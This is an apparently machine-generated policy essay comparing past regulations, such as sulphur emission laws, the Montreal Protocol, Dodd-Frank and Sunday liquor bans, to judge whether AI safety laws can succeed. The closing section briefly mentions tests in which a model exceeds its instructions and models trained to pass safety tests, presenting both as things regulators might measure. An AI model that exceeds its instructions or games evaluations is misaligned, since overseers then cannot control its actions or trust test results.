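It is less clear whether the act made large banks safe. They now hold considerably more capital to absorb losses, but in 2016 Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers found little sign in market prices that investors considered the major banks much less risky than before the crisis. Andreessen is right that Dodd-Frank did not break up the largest banks, but there is only modest support for his stronger claim that it shielded them from competitors.

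### Sunday sales and small brewers

Legislators have often defended Sunday liquor bans as a way to reduce drinking and related crime. A chapter on alcohol law from the Center for Growth and Opportunity cites a 2011 study by Michael Lovenheim and Daniel Steefel that tested part of this claim. They compared fatal road accidents across the United States between 1990 and 2009, when 15 states repealed their bans, and found that repeal made little difference. However, an earlier study of New Mexico alone had reported a substantial increase in alcohol-related crashes.

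Drinkers can buy Sunday's beer on Saturday, which may explain why the Sunday sales bans did so little. Reducing road deaths was also only one of their purposes, and any churchgoer who simply wanted shops closed on the Sabbath got that result.

The chapter also describes how the rules that followed national Prohibition favoured large brewers. Before Prohibition, many local breweries sold beer through their own saloons. After 1933, most states made brewers sell to distributors, who supplied bars and shops. Large brewers, unlike local ones, had helped to shape these rules. The number of breweries fell from 756 in 1934 to 89 in 1978. Mass production contributed to the decline by making beer cheaper, but the rules also left small companies at a disadvantage for decades. The number rose to 8,386 by 2019, after Congress legalised home brewing and states began to allow small brewers to sell directly.

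### Conditions for a good result

| Case | Measurable goal | Choice of method | Access for rivals | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers | Emissions, plus a required percentage cut | Narrow | Western coal lost much of its advantage | Congress added trading in 1990 |
| Sulphur trading | Total tons | Wide | Any method or fuel could compete | EPA could not lower the cap |
| Montreal Protocol | Total of each group of chemicals | Wide | Rival substitutes could compete | Governments tightened it repeatedly |
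| Tobacco settlement | None for smoking | Not applicable | Newcomers faced extra costs | States tightened the rules for outsiders |
| Dodd-Frank | Capital, but no measure of "too big to fail" | Mixed | Strictest rules fell on large banks | Congress loosened it in 2018 |
| Sunday bans | None | None | Legal sellers had to close | Many states repealed them |

The 1977 and 1990 sulphur laws are the most useful comparison because they regulated the same gas and industry. High-sulphur coal producers won favours in both. In 1977 the favour determined how plants had to reduce pollution, which raised the cost of the whole policy. The 1990 law capped total emissions, so its pollution goal was protected regardless of what the producers won.

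Advocates' ability to judge technical details probably mattered too. Most environmental groups celebrated the scrubber rule, and Ackerman and Hassler thought Congress had made engineering decisions beyond its competence. By 1990, the Environmental Defense Fund had economists who helped design the trading scheme. Under the Montreal Protocol, panels of scientists and engineers advised governments on which substitutes were ready, so governments did not have to rely on DuPont's claims.

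The tobacco settlement fits this pattern poorly. It set no target for smoking and made market entry harder, yet smoking fell. One explanation is that the price increase that protected the companies' profits also discouraged smoking. DuPont's interests were similarly aligned with its rule, since it could sell more substitutes as CFCs disappeared. High-sulphur coal producers, by contrast, earned more when power plants burned dirtier coal. It may matter less whether a company profits than whether it profits from the result campaigners want.

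These cases are a poor sample, however. Writers chose them because they are famous, and the Montreal Protocol is famous largely because it worked. Yandle used the scrubber rule because it illustrated his theory well. Six cases are also too few to separate the effects of conditions that often occur together. A better study would list every rule of one type, including those without commercial backers, and compare the results. Horpedahl's list of Arkansas liquor petitions comes closer, but it covers only who won.

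### Which conditions AI safety rules meet

AI safety rules do fairly well at giving companies a choice of methods and letting rivals compete. The California, New York and Illinois laws let developers choose their own precautions and exempt companies with low revenue from the heaviest duties.

The European Commission has more power to change its computing threshold than the EPA had to change the sulphur cap, while California would need a new law to change its own. Companies can also use a revision to weaken a rule, as they did with Dodd-Frank.

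Technical expertise outside the AI companies is growing, but METR and Britain's AI Security Institute need the developers' cooperation. Scientists could detect banned CFCs without the manufacturers' cooperation, by sampling the air.

Above all, AI safety rules lack an agreed measure of safety. Broughel prefers performance standards, such as requiring self-driving cars to recognise objects with a set level of accuracy. Nobody has agreed on a comparable figure for the risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. Computing thresholds measure how much computation went into training a model, and Illinois's audits measure how well a developer followed its own plan, so neither measures safety itself.

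Waiting for results will not solve this problem, because disasters are rare. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, and a good law would halve it (both figures are invented). The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90 per cent without the law and 95 per cent with it. Someone who initially gave the law a 50 per cent chance of working should raise that only to 51 per cent after ten years without a catastrophe. It would take more than 400 such years to reach 90 per cent.

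Legislators could instead measure more frequent events, such as thefts of model weights or tests in which a model exceeds its instructions. Incident reports are a start, but their number may rise simply because a new law requires them. Independent testers could give more comparable figures by running the same tests on each new model, if developers did not train their models to pass those tests.
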